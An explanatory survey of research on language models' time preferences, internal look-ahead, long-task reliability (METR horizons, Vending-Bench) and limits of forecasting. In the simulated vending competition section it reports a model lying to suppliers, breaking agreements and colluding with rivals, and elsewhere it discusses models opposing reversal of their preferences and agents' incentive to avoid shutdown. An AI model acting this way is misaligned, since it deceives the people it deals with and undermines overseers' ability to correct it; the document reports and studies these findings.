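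The discount rate affects how far ahead these incentives reach. Suppose the shop makes the same profit every year forever. For an agent that discounts at 2% a year, profits more than ten years away make up 82% of the total value, so it has a strong reason to secure its position for the long run. At 50% a year, they make up less than 2%. Such an agent would gain little from protecting its position a decade from now, but it could still have a reason to avoid being shut down tomorrow.

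### Offering language models money now or later

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same kinds of choices that researchers give people. They told the models to act as survey participants who were paid in tokens and to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number one month to three years after that, with implied interest rates from 5% to 200% a year. GPT-3.5 chose the larger reward 22% of the time, and a higher interest rate made no difference. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but chose the larger reward only 16% of the time, or 34.5% when it reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, its choices implied a discount rate above 100% a year in all 22 languages tested, while the human studies that Goli and Singh used for comparison all found rates below 100%.

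Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, also found models less patient than people. They asked nine models to choose between up to $1,000 immediately and $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years. Only three models passed a basic test, which required them to value money less the later it came and to prefer some money to none. All three discounted future money more steeply than people do.

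Newer models have looked much more patient. *EconEvals* (2025) tested 16 models by having them choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options half the time, and calculated the interest rate that best fitted each model's answers. The rates ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Recent models tended to answer more consistently than older ones.

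Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a standard questionnaire and found values of k three to eight times lower in language models than in people. To make the studies comparable, the table gives their results as the present value of a dollar received a year from now. For the questionnaire results, this requires extrapolating the hyperbolic formula to a full year.

| Who chose | Discounting | Value now of $1 in a year |
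|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in English and dollars (2023) | 119% a year | 46 cents |
| People in earlier dollar experiments | 4% to 30% a year | 77 to 96 cents |
| Language models, questionnaire (2026) | k of about 0.0016 to 0.0043 per day | 39 to 63 cents |
| People, same questionnaire | k of about 0.013 per day | 17 cents |
| 16 models choosing for a user (2025) | 3.8% to 11.4% a year | 90 to 96 cents |

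GPT-4, at 46 cents, appeared less patient than people, while the models that took the questionnaire, at 39 to 63 cents, appeared more patient. The conclusions are opposite mainly because the human figures used in the comparisons are so different. A claim that language models are more or less patient than people therefore means little unless both took the same test, and even then the result may not hold on another test.

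For the same reason, better models may not fully explain the fall from over 100% a year to under 12%. Goli and Singh asked the models to choose as a survey participant would, while the 2025 test had them choose for a user and explain why. A model that answers as a financial adviser might apply an ordinary interest rate. The range of offers also differed. The 2025 test offered at most $120 for a one-year wait, so it couldn't have detected a rate above 20% at that delay.

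In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers gave models a choice between a smaller sum now and about $25, $55 or $85 later. A consistent discounter should become more willing to wait as the extra payment grows, and less willing as the delay grows. Most models, including several that reason before they answer, didn't show this pattern.

### The shape of the discount curve

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether models discount exponentially or hyperbolically. The models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, for example, the model discounted money at that delay by half. The researchers then fitted exponential and hyperbolic formulas to the results, leaving out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

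GPT-4o's answers fitted the hyperbolic formula closely and the exponential one poorly. In more capable models, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit was worse. *Utility Engineering* takes this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbola falls more slowly than an exponential curve at long delays.

But the weight a model gives to the future depends on how steep the curve is as well as on its shape. A payment of $1,000 in ten years is worth about $21 now to a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.013 per day, and $614 to an exponential discounter with a rate of 5% a year. The hyperbolic discounter gives more weight than the exponential one only to money more than about 130 years away. A hyperbolic fit is better evidence that a model's answers resemble people's than that the model is patient.

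### Wording and imitation

A model may answer like a person because it learned from text that people wrote. Goli and Singh found some signs of this when they compared GPT-4's answers across languages. In some languages, such as German and Mandarin, speakers can talk about the future without marking it in the verb, and several studies have found that speakers of these languages are more patient. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, with lower discount rates in these languages (172% to 195% a year) than in the others (195% to 221%).

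The differences between individual languages were much larger. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. When it reasoned step by step, the order of the languages changed substantially. If GPT-4 had a single underlying time preference, the language of the question shouldn't have mattered so much.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions could change a model's patience. The researchers gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment started at 20 cents and fell by one cent with each choice, and the models had to name the first choice at which they would wait. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their answers by close to the largest amount the test allowed when told to be future-oriented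 or present-oriented. Some models, including GPT-4o, changed their answers in the opposite direction from the instruction. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. No model's answers varied reliably with whether it was told to be a person in Iran, the USA or Europe.

We can learn little from this test about how patient a model is, because the sums are so small. Anyone who discounts at less than about 140% a year should start waiting at the second question, so the test can't distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 100%. A DeepSeek model started waiting at the seventh question, which means it preferred 15 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, turning down a return of nearly 15,000% a year.

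When asked how it had chosen, the DeepSeek model replied that it had no use for money and had used research on hyperbolic discounting to estimate a typical person's answer. When given the same list again, it started waiting at the fifth question instead. Qwen3 gave a similar explanation, and its answer moved from the fifth question to the fourth. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but the unstable answers are consistent with imitation of a range of human responses.

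Small changes in wording don't always affect a model's answers. *EconEvals* tested six models on a question that gave the user one of 36 names. The names had no significant effect, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the results. But when the question specified the interest rate the user wanted, every model tested followed it in at least 94% of choices. A model's default patience may therefore matter little when its instructions specify a rate.

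### From stated choices to conduct

None of these models received any money, and saying they would wait is different from acting on a long-term plan. Rios-Sialer and colleagues came closer to testing planning by adding a deadline. They asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and sometimes set a deadline one to five years away, which only the smaller sum could meet. With a deadline, Qwen3-4B, a small model whose preference was otherwise stable, chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would arrive too late. Its choice depended mainly on which option was listed first.

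Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 95% to 100% accurate at choosing the sum that could arrive in time. Some smaller Claude models managed this with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. A consistent preference between sooner and later rewards therefore doesn't show that a model can take account of when things will happen.

The researchers also looked for the preference inside Qwen3-4B. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity multiplied the odds that it would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. In open-ended answers, the same method shifted the model between dealing with immediate problems and planning for the longer term. This suggests that the preference can affect more than multiple-choice answers. However, the researchers tested only one small model this way, and stronger interventions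 made its writing worse.

*Utility Engineering* compares models' stated preferences with their answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had rated highest just over 60% of the time. Both the preferences and the answers are only stated choices, and none of the questions required a model to give something up now for a later benefit.

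*Utility Engineering* also offers some indirect evidence on Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems will protect their goals. Researchers asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, and larger models opposed large reversals more than smaller models did. The paper notes that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

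## How far language-model agents look ahead and carry out plans

An agent that values later rewards still has to work out which actions lead to them and then take those actions. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they might choose each token without planning later ones. To test whether neural networks plan ahead, researchers have examined their internal activity.

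### Look-ahead inside a network

Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning because the last word has to fit both the rhyme and the sense of the line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers split the model's internal activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. "Rabbit" is the seventh word of that line, so the model represented a possible ending seven words ahead.

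These features affected what the model wrote. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model switched to wording that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In a test on the carrot couplet, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break.

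Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one. Their method also gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in three other model families. In all three, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the end of the first line, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information when choosing its words, so a future word can be readable in a model's activity without being part of a plan.

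Earlier work on chess found similar look-ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They used the network without the search, so it picked each move after processing the current position once. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't.

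For each puzzle, researchers replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where the player would move next, after the opponent's reply, had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential square with no obvious role in the puzzle, the equivalent fall was from 50% to 37%. A simple program trained on the network's activity could also predict the landing square of that later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for one trained on an untrained network's activity.

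That is a look-ahead of two turns, one by each player. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network could process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one sequence of moves, though this varied a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that habits from training can override the network's look-ahead, so it doesn't always act on what it finds. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

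### Preparing for later words

A model can hold information about later words without having computed it for them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for this information. In the first, called pre-caching, the model computes something that isn't needed for the present token but is useful for later ones. In the second, called breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the present token also happens to help with later ones.

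To separate the two, the researchers compared ordinary models with "myopic" ones. Ordinary training adjusts how a model processes each token partly to reduce errors on later tokens, which encourages pre-caching. Myopic training blocks the influence of those later errors, much as MONA stops later rewards from affecting how an agent learns earlier steps.

With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the difference was minor. The average error (cross-entropy) was 3.28 for the ordinary model and 3.40 for the myopic one, so the ordinary model gave the correct next token about 13% more probability on average. A third version, which couldn't use its processing of earlier tokens at all, had an error of 5.33, so the ordinary model gave the correct token nearly eight times as much probability as this version did. Most of the benefit of earlier processing therefore came from breadcrumbs.

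Wu and colleagues also built an artificial task that a small model could do well only by preparing. The model received a series of numbers and sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the last ten and add up the results. The ordinary model learned to calculate the function for each number as it arrived, ready for use up to ten positions later. The myopic model did little or no better than one that always answers zero. Pre-caching also mattered more in larger language models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. That is small by current standards, so the GPT-2 result may understate how much today's models prepare.

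Later studies also give mixed results. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) looked at predictions up to five tokens ahead in the model Gemma 2. The features most useful for these predictions tended to be features the model needed for the current token anyway, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. When models produced text from an artificial grammar, their activity before each token mainly concerned the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it also contained a good deal of information about later steps.

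These distances are all short: a line of verse, a few chess moves or about ten numbers. A language model can look further ahead by writing out a plan and rereading it as it works, and an agent can do the same with notes. Its reach then depends more on whether it can follow a long plan correctly than on what it can hold in one pass through the network.

### How small errors limit long tasks

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. The number of steps that an agent can complete with probability s is

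n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 80% odds | Steps at even odds | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 | almost zero |
| 99% | 22 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 | 90% |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. If an agent places one order a day for a shop, its chance of a year without a mistake is under 3% when it gets 99% of orders right and 69% when it gets 99.9% right.

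In practice one bad order wouldn't ruin the shop, because the agent could return the goods or sell them at a discount. Correcting errors has the same effect as making fewer of them, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes in time does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and fixes none.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how well models carry out a plan they are given. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by the fifteenth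 turn.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant success rate, partly because they had to process more and more text. To test whether their own mistakes also contributed, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the models made at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a run of mistakes with more mistakes. Very large models performed well with a long, correct record but still got worse when it contained errors.

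Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models without this training, deleting the record of earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up more than about six numbers. The table shows the longest sum that four reasoning models from 2025 got right at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the success rate per step needed for that result if errors were independent.

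| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5, at the top of the table, could do 18 times as many steps as the model at the bottom, although the two differ by less than 0.2 percentage points per step. Sinha and colleagues describe success on this task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and more than one plan may work. A model could add the numbers in parallel groups, so the single-turn results don't strictly require thousands of steps in sequence.

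### METR's task horizons

Most published task horizons come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its method. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of software and research tasks. It then ran each model on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, it fitted a curve to each model's results:

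chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% task horizon. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
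| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from a table that METR (2026) published in January with a new version of its task collection. In that table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months in METR's original study. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

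METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates with new results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks in the original collection took people 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). If a model still succeeds at least half the time on the longest tasks available, its estimated time horizon depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data. A result of "at least 16 hours" is therefore best read as a lower limit, which can't show whether the next model's horizon has doubled.

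Estimates within the tested range are uncertain too. When METR re-estimated 14 models with the new tasks, the results changed but generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. Horizons at high success rates are harder to estimate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Moss in which allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and METR's headline figures cover only software and research.

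METR measures task horizons in human working time, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can predict what will happen in 16 hours. An analyst might take an hour to estimate whether a supplier will go bankrupt within a year. By METR's measure that is a short task, even though the forecast covers a year.

The tasks also test different abilities. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's tasks all had automatic scoring and involved no other agents. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and try again. If the shop's agent orders too many winter coats in August, it may not find out until December, when it's too late to change the order. Success on long software tasks shows that an agent can keep track of its work and recover from mistakes it can see, but it gives little evidence of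 how well the agent anticipates events it can't test or control.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Ord noticed that a very simple model fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Because this chance (the hazard rate, in survival analysis) is constant, the agent's success rate declines exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and its 50% task horizon is its half-life.

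This would explain why an agent that can complete a one-day task may fail at a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, its chance of getting through both is 25%. The model also predicts shorter horizons at higher levels of reliability. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

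Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a measured 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better at correcting earlier mistakes, but the data also mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

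Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall:

chance of success = exp[−(t/s)^κ]

The constant s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Zhao reports that Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his earlier constant-hazard model was probably wrong. The two models differ most for tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. With κ at 0.7 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, an agent would have a 32% chance of completing a 24-hour task, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But its 99% horizon would be under two minutes instead of ten.

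Zhao argues that these curves can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Overall, the agent succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Its chance of getting through the next hour therefore appears to rise, from 70% in the first hour to 76% in the second (53/70) and 81% in the third (43/53), even though the chance is constant within every task. The apparent rise occurs because hard tasks make up a smaller share of the successes as tasks get longer.

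Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two effects. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. In the example, each happens 53% of the time. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than that, the second hour of a two-hour task must be riskier than the first.

Zhao found this sign of a rising hazard in all five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The calculation assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every task length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The same result could appear if human working time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI system.

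More direct evidence comes from experiments that lengthen the same task. In the running-total task, the hazard rose for models that answered directly, because their errors made further errors more likely. Reasoning removed that effect. In its original study, METR attributed the growth in task horizons partly to models' better ability to adapt to mistakes. Whether an agent becomes more or less reliable during a long task probably depends on whether it notices its errors before they affect later steps.

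### Running a simulated business

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, comes closer to the example of an agent that runs a shop for a year. The agent manages a simulated vending machine business for a full year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. It has to order stock, set prices, deal with late or failed deliveries, and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model's main score is an average over five runs.

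According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test, the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments. Its score is the money it has at the end. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more than the model can process at once, so the system removes older text as it goes. The agent therefore needs notes and reminders to use in November what it learned in March.

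An agent can lose money on a bad order and still end the year with a profit, so its result in the test depends heavily on how well it recovers from mistakes. If every message had to be right, an agent with a success rate of 99.9% per message would have at most a 5% chance of completing the year.

When Andon Labs introduced the test, it calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. The models available then earned far less. They were getting better at keeping the business going over a long period but still lacked some of the analytical skill needed to run it well.

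In a later version, three models ran competing machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers. The $11,182 isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, since an agent with no competitors doesn't have to share its customers.

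An agent can end a simulated year with a high balance by repeating good short-term decisions, such as checking its sales every day, restocking what sold and adjusting its prices, without making a year-long plan. To test foresight, the simulation would need to include choices that cost money now and pay off only months later, like ordering winter coats in August, and score them separately.

In an experiment called Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic let a language model run a real shop. The model could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but the shop lost money in the first phase. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes this to compounding mistakes and to discounts that customers could exploit. Results improved in the second phase, when the shop got a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional roles. Because these changes were made together,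 the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

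## Why predictions get worse with lead time

An agent that orders winter coats in August relies on a prediction about December. Predictions usually lose accuracy as lead time grows, and some of that loss would remain even if the agent had a perfect model of its business. Small errors in what it knows about the present grow, unforeseen events occur, the business changes, and people react to forecasts. Errors in a learned model add to the loss.

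### Chaos

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon develop very differently, even though fixed rules determine every step. The weather is the standard example. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, so every forecast starts from a slightly wrong state, and the error grows with lead time.

While the error is small, it grows exponentially, like a debt at compound interest. The time before it becomes too large is

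T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here T is the predictability time, δ is the error in the starting measurement and Δ is the largest error the user can accept. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which small errors grow. If errors double every two days, λ is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. The table shows how long a temperature forecast would then stay accurate to within 5°C.

| Error in the starting measurement | Predictability time |
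|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 11.3 days |
| 0.01°C | 17.9 days |
| 0.001°C | 24.6 days |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by ln(10)/λ, or about 6.6 days, so extending it by about 13 days takes a hundredfold improvement.

The formula sets no upper limit on T, but it holds only while both δ and Δ are very small. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, calculate how small they would have to be in turbulent air. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies up to a kilometre across, both δ and Δ would have to be below the speed of the smallest eddies. By their formula, keeping the error below that speed for just 100 seconds would require a starting error smaller than that speed by a factor with more than 13,000 digits. The random motion of molecules would disturb the air by far more than an error that small.

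### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

Weather forecasts can be useful days ahead because the errors that matter to forecasters are in large features, which change slowly. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) argued that such forecasts still have a limit that no improvement in measurement can extend.

A storm contains clouds, and the clouds contain smaller eddies. Errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread upwards until they affect the whole storm. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the consequence with a simplified example. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, treats the air in each box as uniform, and predicts storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller features. But if errors in those features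 grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 days = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the original range if each halving of their size added half as much range as the step before. The ratio of a half is for illustration. In the standard theory of turbulence, which Valadão and colleagues use, halving the size of an eddy multiplies its characteristic time by about 0.63. With that ratio, the limit is about 2.7 times the original range.

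Lorenz tested the idea with a simple mathematical model of a flow about as large and energetic as the Earth's atmosphere. In the model, features the size of a single cloud could be predicted at most about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. These limits existed only if small features contained enough of the total energy.

*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to his model is that its equations describe two-dimensional flow, while Lorenz emphasised results for a spread of energy across scales that is typical of three-dimensional turbulence. Palmer notes that nobody knows whether the full equations of fluid motion have the limit on prediction found in Lorenz's model. Durran and Weyn (2016) add that extremely small errors hardly matter in practice, because slight errors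 in measuring large features affect forecasts far more. Better measurements of large features can therefore still extend forecasts, up to whatever limit the small features impose.

Palmer puts the average limit for predicting day-to-day weather at around two weeks, but it varies with the state of the atmosphere. Forecasters estimate the limit at a given time by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the results stay close together, the weather is predictable.

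### Random shocks

Even a perfect measurement of the present can't reveal events that nothing yet points to. Suppose a shop's sales average £500,000 a year, with a standard deviation of £100,000. Each year, nine tenths of the previous year's gap from the average remains, and a random shock moves sales up or down. The correlation between one year's sales and the next year's is then 0.9.

Suppose a company's annual sales average £500,000, and any gap from that average is expected to shrink by 10% a year. If sales are £600,000 this year, the best forecast for next year is £590,000. After h years, the expected gap is 0.9^h of the original, and the share of the variance in sales that can be predicted from this year's sales is 0.9^(2h).

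| Years ahead | Best forecast | Share of variance predictable | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £590,000 | 81% | £44,000 |
| 2 | £581,000 | 66% | £59,000 |
| 5 | £559,000 | 35% | £81,000 |
| 10 | £535,000 | 12% | £94,000 |
| 20 | £512,000 | 1.5% | £99,000 |

As lead time grows, the forecast moves back toward the long-run average and its typical error approaches the standard deviation of sales. This happens even without chaos, because shocks accumulate between the forecast and the outcome and gradually make this year's sales useless for predicting it.

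Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *Statistical tests of the predictive content*, call a forecast useless from the lead time at which the variance of its errors is no smaller than the variance of the series. Beyond that lead time, a forecaster could do as well by always giving the series average. In the shop's case, a forecast from a perfect model approaches this point but never reaches it, while one from a flawed model can reach it within a few years and then do worse than the average.

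Economic series lose predictability at very different rates. In *Measuring Predictability*, Diebold and Kilian studied American investment since the Second World War, forecasting each series from its own past values. They measured predictability as the percentage by which a forecast's expected squared error falls below that of a forecast ten years ahead. For total private investment, predictability was nearly 80% one quarter ahead, about 20% one year ahead and essentially zero beyond two years. Changes in business inventories were almost unpredictable more than a year ahead, while investment in structures was still more than 20% predictable five years ahead, although that estimate was quite uncertain.

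### Changes in the process itself

The calculation for the shop assumes that the average and the correlation never change. Suppose a new bypass takes traffic away from the street, and average sales fall permanently to £350,000. A model fitted to the old data will treat the fall as a temporary shock. It will forecast a recovery to about £448,000 in ten years, nearly £100,000 too high.

More data from before the bypass would make this worse, because the model would assign higher confidence to an average that no longer applies. The problem also grows with lead time. If a change this large has a 5% chance of happening each year, the old pattern has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty.

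Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, warned of the same problem in simple climate models. Some of them use the Earth's average temperature to calculate how much sunlight it reflects, based on a relationship fitted to modern measurements. Those measurements all come from a period between ice ages, so the relationship may not hold during an ice age.

A model can learn about some changes from similar ones elsewhere. With records from thousands of shops, it could estimate how often a bypass opens and what usually happens to sales afterwards. It would have much less evidence about a kind of change that has never happened.

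### Reactions to the forecast

Predictions about shoppers, voters and investors can change how those people behave, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the storm. Longer lead times leave more time for this to happen, and people often make long-range forecasts in order to act on them.

Some forecasts help to make themselves true. If people expect prices to rise, they may ask for higher wages and charge more, which raises prices. Other forecasts defeat themselves. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the example of an election in which supporters of a clear favourite stay at home because they expect an easy win. In its formula, if a candidate's chance without any forecast is p, publishing a forecast f changes it to

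0.5ψ + (1 − ψ)p, where ψ = 4(f − 0.5)²

The more confident a published forecast is, the closer it makes the election. If a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 90% lowers that chance to 64%, which makes the forecast wrong. A forecast of 78% would be correct, because publishing it lowers the chance to 78%.

In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), which recounts this history, proves that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently from data, without knowing in advance how people will react.

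He also shows that a calibrated forecast of this kind can explain none of the variation in outcomes. In an extreme case, lenders might follow a published forecast so closely that each shop's chance of failure matches the forecast. A forecaster who gives every shop a 50% chance of failure is then perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.25. One who gives every shop 0% gets a perfect score because lenders keep them all in business, and one who gives every shop 100% also gets a perfect score, but ruins them all.

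A learned model can also distort the data it later learns from. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, its use changes the data, and they fit it again. If the shop's agent predicts weak demand for coats, it will order only a few, so the shop will sell only a few. When the owner retrains the agent on those sales, the low figures will seem to confirm the prediction, even if customers would have bought more.

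### Errors that learned models add

A model can predict what will happen on a distant date in two ways. It can predict next week from this week's data, use that prediction as its input for the week after, and continue until it reaches the date. Researchers call a sequence simulated this way a rollout. The model can also learn to predict what will happen on that date directly from current data.

In a rollout, small errors compound. If the shop's model overestimates sales growth by 1% each week, its forecast for the end of the year will be 68% too high. Random errors do far less damage because they partly cancel. If each weekly error of 1% is equally likely to go either way, the typical error after a year is about 7%. A wrong prediction can also lead the model into situations that its training data didn't cover, where its next prediction is likely to be even worse.

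Direct prediction avoids the error that comes from a model feeding its outputs back into itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares direct and step-by-step prediction in agents that learn from simulated experience. Agents whose models predicted one step at a time performed clearly worse as the simulation grew from one step to five. Another model avoided this source of error by generating the whole sequence at once.

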